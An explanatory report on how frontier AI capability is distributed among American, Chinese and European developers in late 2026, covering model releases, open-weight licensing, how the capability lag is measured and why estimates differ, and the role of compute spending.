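# The distribution of frontier AI capability across the United States, China and Europe, including Mistral and Falcon

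## The developers and the terms used to compare them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. As of December 2026, the most capable publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep them on their own or their partners' servers and sell access. Chinese companies are some months behind and have released many of their best models for anyone to download. Outside those two countries, the best-known developers are Mistral, a company in Paris, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models. The size and causes of these gaps matter to European buyers and regulators, and to anyone who hopes the leading companies could slow down without being overtaken.

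All of these organisations build large language models, which are programs that take in text, and now usually images, and produce text, computer code or commands for other software.

### How a developer makes a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The function's adjustable numbers are its parameters, and their values after training are its weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and a modest amount of software has the model.

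Training starts with random parameter values. The developer runs the model on a passage of text, measures how badly it predicted the next token, and adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens teaches the model a great deal about language and the world. A second phase, post-training, uses sample answers and rewards for finished tasks to turn the model into an assistant, or into an agent that works through long jobs with software tools. A new version number can mean only extra post-training. According to News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the newest model from Moonshot AI of Beijing, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the older Kimi K3 with further training.

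In the simplest design, every parameter is used to process every token. Most large models whose design is public instead use a mixture of experts, in which the developer divides much of the network into blocks called experts and a small trained router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen4-Max, from the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion (about 3%) are active on any one token, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires. The total determines how much memory the machine needs, because the router may select any expert at any moment. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 816 gigabytes, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) describes how two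 Apple desktop computers, with up to a terabyte of memory between them, can hold them all.

Parameter count is a poor guide to capability. V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 552 billion total parameters, but it outscored the company's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro in the October results in Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model*.

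Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in FLOP. A rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model with 22 billion active parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens. That makes 6 × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³), or about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the same estimate. Its figure for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, is about a hundred times larger, though the group labels it speculative. It gives no estimate for many closed American models, because outsiders know neither N nor D.

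### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner. Users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The developer can filter users' requests, monitor for misuse, change the model or cut off a user's access.

An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download. They can then run it on machines they choose, keep their data there and train the model further. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs very powerful hardware, so for most people it is still more practical to use someone else's server, but they can choose whose. The download does not include the filters on the developer's own service, so DeepSeek plans to test future candidates for download with those filters switched off, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais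 avançadas* (2026).

In its strict sense, "open-source" requires more than published weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the developer to release the weights, the training code and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and to let people use it all for any purpose. Few of the models in the news come close to meeting this definition. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence is enough to rule it out, because a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash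 debuts* (Franzen, 2026), but a permissive licence on the weights does not provide the data used to train them. Journalists and companies often call any model with a download link "open-source". Epoch AI uses more exact categories of access, including open weights with unrestricted use, open weights with restricted use, and API access.

One company can offer both closed and open models. Google sells Gemini and gives away a separate family, Gemma, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini* lists under "open models". Meta offers its strongest model only through its API, and released Muse Spark Open three days after that model.

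### The field in December 2026

The table lists each developer's most capable publicly available general model, except for the Technology Innovation Institute, for which it lists the newest language model. All dates are in 2026.

| Developer | Country | Latest flagship | Open or closed | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Closed | Outside investors, among them Amazon and Google; sales of access |
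| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-November) | Closed | Outside investors, among them Microsoft; subscriptions and sales of access |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November) | Closed | Advertising and cloud income |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder (12 October) | Closed | Advertising income |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 October; weights 4 November) | Open-weight | Outside investors |
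| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (10 September; revised 17 October) | Open-weight | Outside investors |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.4 (23 November) | Closed at launch; weights promised | Shareholders; subscriptions |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max (16 November) | Closed | E-commerce and cloud income |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (22 September) | Open-weight | Phones and electric cars |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 (preview, 6 October) | Closed preview; weights promised for the end of October | Outside investors |
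| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Falcon-Emirati (7 October) | Offered through the Falcon Chat service; earlier Falcon models are open-weight | Abu Dhabi government |

The top of the table changes within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before Gemini 4 Carbon became public, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon, cel mai puternic model AI al companiei*, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about a week later. On 18 November Google added Gemini 4 Neon, which Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) presents as capable of frontier-level work at a lower price. The table still includes Carbon because Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) calls it "our most powerful model". Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the company's own flagship in similar words, but the other three American companies have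 the highest scores on public tests.

DeepSeek has been less active. The running list of releases beside an older notice (DeepSeek, 2025) shows V4-Pro on 13 August 2026, V4.1-Flash on 10 September, a revision of V4.1-Flash on 17 October, and no new model since.

Chinese models are less consistently open-weight than they were. Moonshot published the Kimi weights on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, as promised, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms. Z.ai gave no date at launch but says it will publish the weights of GLM-5.4 once safety work is complete, a plan that Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) also reports. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed and promised downloads only of smaller Qwen4 models. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, describes this as a departure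 from earlier Qwen flagships, but the change may be smaller than it sounds, since Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as API-only in September 2025.

Google, Meta, Alibaba and Xiaomi can fund models with money from their other businesses, while Moonshot and DeepSeek have to raise it. Moonshot closed a funding round in October at a valuation of about $50 billion and aims to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan in its latest round, one of the largest ever in China, and also plans to list its shares, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026).

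### What a developer's country means

Falcon comes from the United Arab Emirates, not Europe. Its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati*. Falcon is probably often grouped with Mistral because both became known in 2023 for open-weight models from outside the United States and China. Both also appeal to buyers who want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or customer can keep using without another state's permission. Najwa Aaraj, the institute's chief executive, used the term when presenting the October models, and Mistral emphasizes sovereignty too.

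Mistral and Falcon are no longer close in capability. Falcon-Emirati has 7 billion parameters and specialises in Emirati Arabic, while Mistral Large 4 is a general model with about a trillion. Falcon is not the strongest Emirati line either. According to Qubit's *Megérkezett a Le Chonk, vagyis a Dagi, az EU legjobb AI-modellje*, K2 Horizon, from another Emirati developer, IFM, was the second-best open-weight model from outside China in an October ranking, leaving aside Large 4.

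By the usual convention, a model belongs to the country where its developer has its headquarters. This is simple to apply in most cases, but Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, under both the United States and the United Kingdom because Google is American and the laboratory began in London.

A developer's headquarters can also be a poor guide to where its chips, funding, staff and models come from. Mistral is based in France and trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, but it used 3,800 chips from Nvidia, an American company. Samsung of South Korea led its latest funding round, of €3 billion, and the Dutch machine maker ASML led the one before. One founder came from Google DeepMind and two from Meta's laboratory in Paris. One of those two, Guillaume Lample, had helped to lead work there on Meta's Llama models, so that American family of models was partly developed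 in Paris. Since August Mistral has also offered its customers a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

Other developers also have ties to more than one country. Al Bayan's *الابتكارات البحثية الإماراتية تعزز القدرات الوطنية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) describes the Technology Innovation Institute's international staff and its joint laboratory with Nvidia. Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, has its own chipmaking unit and plans data centres around the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. DeepSeek disclosed on 1 December that it serves V4.1 Flash to large numbers of users on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, the code published with the disclosure also runs on Nvidia chips, so the company has not tied itself to either supplier. The disclosure concerns running a finished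 model, and chips that can do this may still be inadequate for training.

For a foreign customer of a closed model, the location of the developer's headquarters may still matter most, because it determines which government can order the developer to stop providing access. Qubit reports that in June 2026 American export restrictions led Anthropic to cut off users abroad from its strongest models for weeks. Such an order could not have removed weights that someone had already downloaded to a foreign data centre.

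### Unreleased models

Public rankings cover only the models that outsiders can use, and the strongest American models are not among them. Developers have working models before their customers do. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders on 28 October and to paying subscribers 13 days later, on 10 November. Google had announced that model. Developers keep other models internal for longer, and the public may never hear of them, or may hear of them only through a result they produced.

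A developer may hold back a strong model for safety reasons or because the model is useful inside the company. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may get the most value from their best models by using them to build the next ones, since the models write training code and help run experiments. If that is right, a company could benefit from an advance well before it shows up in any ranking.

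Chinese and European developers also withhold some capabilities, at least in cybersecurity. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre reports that the released model solves 81% of the problems on one hard security test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. Mistral has let security specialists and public authorities try a less restricted version of Large 4. But the American companies release more capable models and also withhold whole models, so comparing released models probably understates their lead, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

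## How the gap between countries is measured

Even for models that anyone can use, published estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from about one month to about eight, while two widely quoted figures express the lead as a percentage, at around 3%. The estimates differ mostly because the testers measured different things.

### Score gap and lag

The score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test on the same day. The lag is a length of time: how long ago the leader reached the score that the follower has now. If A(t) is the best American score up to date t and B(t) is the best Chinese score, then

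Score gap = A(t) − B(t)

Lag = t − (the first date on which A reached B(t))

Epoch AI, for example, combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, scored 158.2. The best Chinese model at the time, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had been released three days earlier and scored 151.6, so the score gap was 6.6 points. The first American model to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, so the lag was just over five months.

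If the leader improves at a steady rate, the lag is the score gap divided by that rate, so a small gap can mean a long lag when progress is slow. Between March 2023 and June 2024, the best American ECI score rose only from about 126 (GPT-4) to 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so a developer four points behind at the end of that period was 15 months behind. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 158, about a point a month, so a four-point gap would have been a lag of roughly four months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made this point about Moonshot's July flagship in *On Kimi K3*. He guessed that it was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

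Both measures also depend on the date of the comparison. Between Chinese releases B(t) stays constant, so the lag grows by one day every day, then drops when a better Chinese model comes out. The score gap jumps whenever an American company releases a stronger model. A comparison made in the week of a Chinese launch therefore tends to show China at its closest. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K2.6 was three points behind the leaders at its release in April 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K2.6*, 2026). Kimi K3 was also three points behind at its release in July, with a score of 57 against 60 for Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

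The lag as defined here is backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), also estimated a forward-looking lag, the time Chinese models will need to reach the leader's present level. The leader was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations in April. If the Chinese trend on the ECI continued, Chinese models would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its release, while the backward-looking lag in July was between four and five months. The forward-looking figure is a forecast and could easily be wrong, but it is closer to what people usually mean when they ask how long a lead will last.

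### How item response theory turns test results into one score

Measuring the gap as a single lag requires placing all models on a single scale. This is harder than averaging percentages because developers release new models every few weeks, old tests become too easy, and few models take all the same tests. Epoch AI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both address this with item response theory, a method that exam designers developed for human students. It treats each model as a student with an unknown ability and each task as a question with an unknown difficulty.

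In the version that CAISI (2026) used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between ability a and difficulty d. On CAISI's points scale this is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The tester records which models solved which tasks, and a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. If every model took the same tasks, this simple version would rank the models by how many they solved, but it can also place models that took different tests on one scale, as long as the tests overlap enough. CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 sets of tasks and gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

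DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each with a margin of 28. To see what the difference of 460 means, it helps to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The earlier evaluation gives a factor of three for every 200 points, which is the same rule rounded, since the square root of ten is about 3.16. So 460 points multiply the odds by

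10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 to 1, or about 93%. Allowing for the margins of error, the rate is between about 92% and 95%.

The same 460-point gap produces different gaps in success rate depending on how hard the task is. Where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, only nine percentage points more. Where DeepSeek succeeds 5% of the time, it predicts 43% for GPT-5.5. An easy test can therefore make two unequal models look nearly equal. In CAISI's own results, for example, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 44% and 78% on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language.

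The ECI uses a related statistical model on coarser data. As scaling01 explains, it uses a model's overall score on each test instead of its result on each task, and it estimates the ability needed to score 50% on each test and how steeply scores rise with ability. A test with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

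Both methods assume that a single number describes a model's ability. If a model is excellent at web design and mediocre at mathematics, the number falls somewhere in between, depending on how many tests of each kind the tester included.

### Published estimates

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which compared the best Chinese and American ECI scores for every day from 2023 to December 2025, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Kimi K2.5 narrowly passed it in January 2026, about nine months after o3's release, according to Epoch's later figures.

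Epoch AI then compared open-weight models with closed ones, and found that the open models lagged by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This is almost a comparison of China with the United States, since the leading open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed models American. The four-month lag can't be compared directly with the earlier seven-month figure for China, because Epoch AI changed its rule for catching up. It recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch AI's earlier study of open and closed models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months, so on that comparison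 the lag had grown slightly.

In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 from August 2025. In July it found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, about level with GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag for cybersecurity alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI gave models 70 separate security problems, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated computer networks, one of which required 32 steps that the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.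 It then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the release dates. The seven-month figure came from the simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

Several testers examined the same three Chinese models, which makes their results easier to compare.

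| Model | Tester | What the tester measured | Closest American models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek | Tests the company selected | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Separate security problems | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | General capability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
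| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Separate security problems | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | ECI, preliminary score | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

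None of these estimates covers a model released after July 2026, so they do not include the American releases of the autumn.

The percentages are gaps in scores. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, using ratings from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the lead at 3% in October. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast the leader was improving. A percentage gap also depends on where the rating scale starts. On the ECI in April, Kimi K2.6 was 4% below GPT-5.5 and five months behind it. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same difference would have been 11%.

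Arena ratings use the same kind of scale as CAISI's, with 400 points for a factor of ten in the odds. The best models have ratings near 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. This small advantage reflects the preferences of people who mostly ask everyday questions. A model can please them nearly as well as the leader does and still fail far more often at a day's work in software engineering.

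### Kimi K3.1 Pro on two versions of one index

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, days before Artificial Analysis replaced version 4 of its index with version 5. The model ranked fourth in the world on version 4, three points behind the leader, but was 11 to 12 points behind the same leader on version 5. Neither model had changed, so the increase of eight or nine points came entirely from the new test.

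New American models then widened the gap by another six or seven points. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on version 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 later overtook it. By early December, according to the entrepreneur 祁, Fable 5.2 had 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47, 18 points behind the leader. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held nearly all of the top ten places.

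A little more than half of the 15-point growth in the gap over about six weeks therefore came from the change of test. This division is rough because a point on version 4 is not the same size as a point on version 5, and Artificial Analysis made minor revisions to version 5 in the meantime. For this reason, Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model designs, records the date and version of every score he takes from the index.

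A revision of the index can lower a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the new model a score of 57 and reported a gain of 13 points on K2.6. That puts K2.6 at 44, ten points lower than in April.

Version 5 gives office work, coding, science and general questions a quarter of the weight each, according to Artificial Analysis. It includes long projects with thousands of input files, changes to real software, and research-level physics problems. 祁 notes that the revision also added non-public questions, and thinks the new version may have exposed a difference in long, complex work that earlier tests had missed. That seems plausible, but a harder test would probably have widened the gap even if it had revealed nothing new. As the calculation with DeepSeek V4 Pro showed, a fixed difference in ability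 produces a small difference in scores on easy tasks and a large one on tasks of medium difficulty.

The fall from three points behind to 18 points behind therefore does not show how many months Kimi K3.1 Pro lags. Calculating that would require the version 5 scores of older American models, to find the first that reached 47. The lag must have grown by about six weeks between the model's release and early December, because Moonshot released nothing stronger in that time.

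### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI calculated the eight-month figure from the full set of models, so its cost filter did not affect it. Excluding expensive models could have moved the result in either direction. CAISI used the filter only to choose an American model for a price comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It removed models that performed much worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public tests or cost much more per token, which left GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven tests in that comparison.

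CAISI is also an office of the American government, which has an interest in showing an American lead. Its methods give some protection against bias. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check the setup. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own instructions on the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5 to 10%. CAISI and AISI, the British institute, also matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model, Claude Opus 4.6, on cybersecurity. AISI is not fully independent of CAISI, since the two work together and published a joint test of Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But Epoch AI, which is not a government body, found an average gap of seven months. If national interest affects CAISI's figure, it probably does so through the choice of what to test, such as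 giving cybersecurity a fifth of the weight.

DeepSeek also had a stake in the result, and the choice of tests made a larger difference in its case. On the company's published results, V4 Pro was about two months behind. When CAISI added tests missing from the company's report, the lag grew to eight months.

One explanation for such a difference is contamination. If a model's training data includes the questions of a public test, or close copies of them, the model can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Developers can also train specifically for well-known tests. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, and suggests that developers of open-weight models may optimise harder for public tests. CAISI's results appear to support this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored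 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and kept private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The results for GPT-5.4 mini weaken that reading. This small American model scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same scores as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Unless OpenAI also overtrained it on public tests, the simplest explanation is that PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones better than SWE-Bench Verified does. DeepSeek also scored far below GPT-5.5, 32% to 71%, on CAISI's collection of hacking puzzles, which CAISI describes as public.

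A clearer counterexample came in July, when Kimi K3 ranked second on AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects that Artificial Analysis keeps entirely private. Kimi K3 was rated 1,543, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis. Under version 5's conversion formula, that difference is worth about a quarter of a point on the whole index. Kimi K3 could not have achieved this by memorising answers. The index also used private questions before Kimi K3.1 Pro fell on version 5. In September, version 4.2 had added AA-Briefcase and given private questions more weight to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Contamination probably inflates some Chinese scores, but it is hard to see it as the main reason for the disagreement.

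The size of the measured gap depends on which tasks are tested. Moonshot reported 35 test results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested either vision or work as an agent, few involved serious mathematics, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long texts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI ran separately, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. But Kimi K3 was at the frontier in web design and in writing fast code for AI chips.

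This also explains much of the difference between one month and five in the table. The Artificial Analysis index in July gave 58% of its weight to agent work and fairly short coding tasks, where Kimi K3 was strong. The ECI covers a wider range and accounts for the difficulty of each test. scaling01 therefore treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as the better measure of general capability. A company choosing a coding assistant may reasonably care more about everyday usefulness. A government that wants to know when others will have a particular dangerous ability would learn more from a direct test of that ability than from either average.

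Testers also differ in how much effort they allow. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase and cost more to run there than Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI and AISI limit the number of tokens a model may use, which can lower the score of a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer.

An unreleased American model that is far above every public model increases the true score gap, but it does not change the backward-looking lag, which depends only on when an American model first reached China's present level. In July, scaling01 estimated Claude Mythos Preview at 161 on the ECI and Kimi K3 at about 155.5, and found that including Mythos Preview did not change the lag. The lag would change if companies in one country took longer to release finished models than companies in the other. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before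 the company announced it. If American companies typically wait six weeks longer than Chinese ones, a measured lag of five months is really about six and a half.

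## Computing power, money and distillation as causes of the gap

American developers reach a given score first mainly because they have far more computing power (compute) and money to buy it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* puts Anthropic's compute spending that year at $4.1 billion for research and training, about 13 times the Chinese pair's $320 million, and $2.7 billion for running finished models, roughly 50 times the pair's.

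Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai is among China's largest technology companies, so the ratio is probably smaller for Alibaba, which has its own cloud business. The Anthropic figures are based on press reports, which Epoch AI expects to be close to the final accounts.

### How compute becomes capability

Developers use most of their research compute for experiments. To test a new network design or mix of training data, they train models with and without the change and compare the results. They usually do this at several model sizes, because some improvements appear only in large models. A company with ten times the compute can test ten times as many ideas, or test them closer to full scale.

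Ideas that work go into a large training run. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, more compute allows more parameters, more training text or both, which improves the model's predictions. The training run uses a small share of a leading company's total compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports, citing figures from Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days.

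Reinforcement learning has used a growing amount of compute since 2024. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, many times. A checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Each attempt can run to thousands of tokens, so the compute needed rises with the number and length of attempts. Kaplan's figures show how much reinforcement learning adds to capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training. Yet on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1, which had far more reinforcement learning, scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than either but scores only 137.

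Companies also need chips to run finished models. With more chips, a company can serve more customers, give the model longer to reason about each question, and use more copies of the model for its own research. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users.

### Why a follower needs less

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability keeps falling as methods and data improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of the speed: Epoch AI's halving every eight months, a threefold yearly gain from a study of open models, and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, a follower who arrives L months after the leader needs

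C(follower) = C(leader) / g^(L/12)

With g = 3 and a lag of seven months, the divisor is about 1.9, so the follower needs roughly half the leader's compute.

The same formula shows that general progress can't be the full explanation. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to wait until g^(L/12) reached ten, which takes 25 months at a threefold yearly gain. Chinese developers have usually reached the same level in well under a year. If the tenfold gap applies to their training runs too, they must be getting a further factor of about five from something other than general progress.

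Copying may be one reason followers can catch up quickly and with less computing power. The leader pays for the experiments that fail, while the follower knows which direction worked and can often guess the rest. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that o1 took ten times as much, though the o1 figure is speculative. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information.

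Copying has limits, however. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they are evidently not just copying known methods. Leaders can also copy followers, easily so when followers publish their methods. And leaders can hire followers' researchers by offering higher pay. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

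Better training data may matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the result may not hold at the frontier. If it does, a developer trying to catch up gains most from good data, which it can get cheaply from a stronger model's answers.

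### Computing capacity by country and company

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the bank MUFG, gives 75% for the United States, 15% for China and under 5% for the European Union. MUFG's figure for China is about 50% higher than Epoch AI's, which suggests how rough these estimates are.

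The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power).

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
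| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that all of China had about two million at the time, not much more than OpenAI alone.

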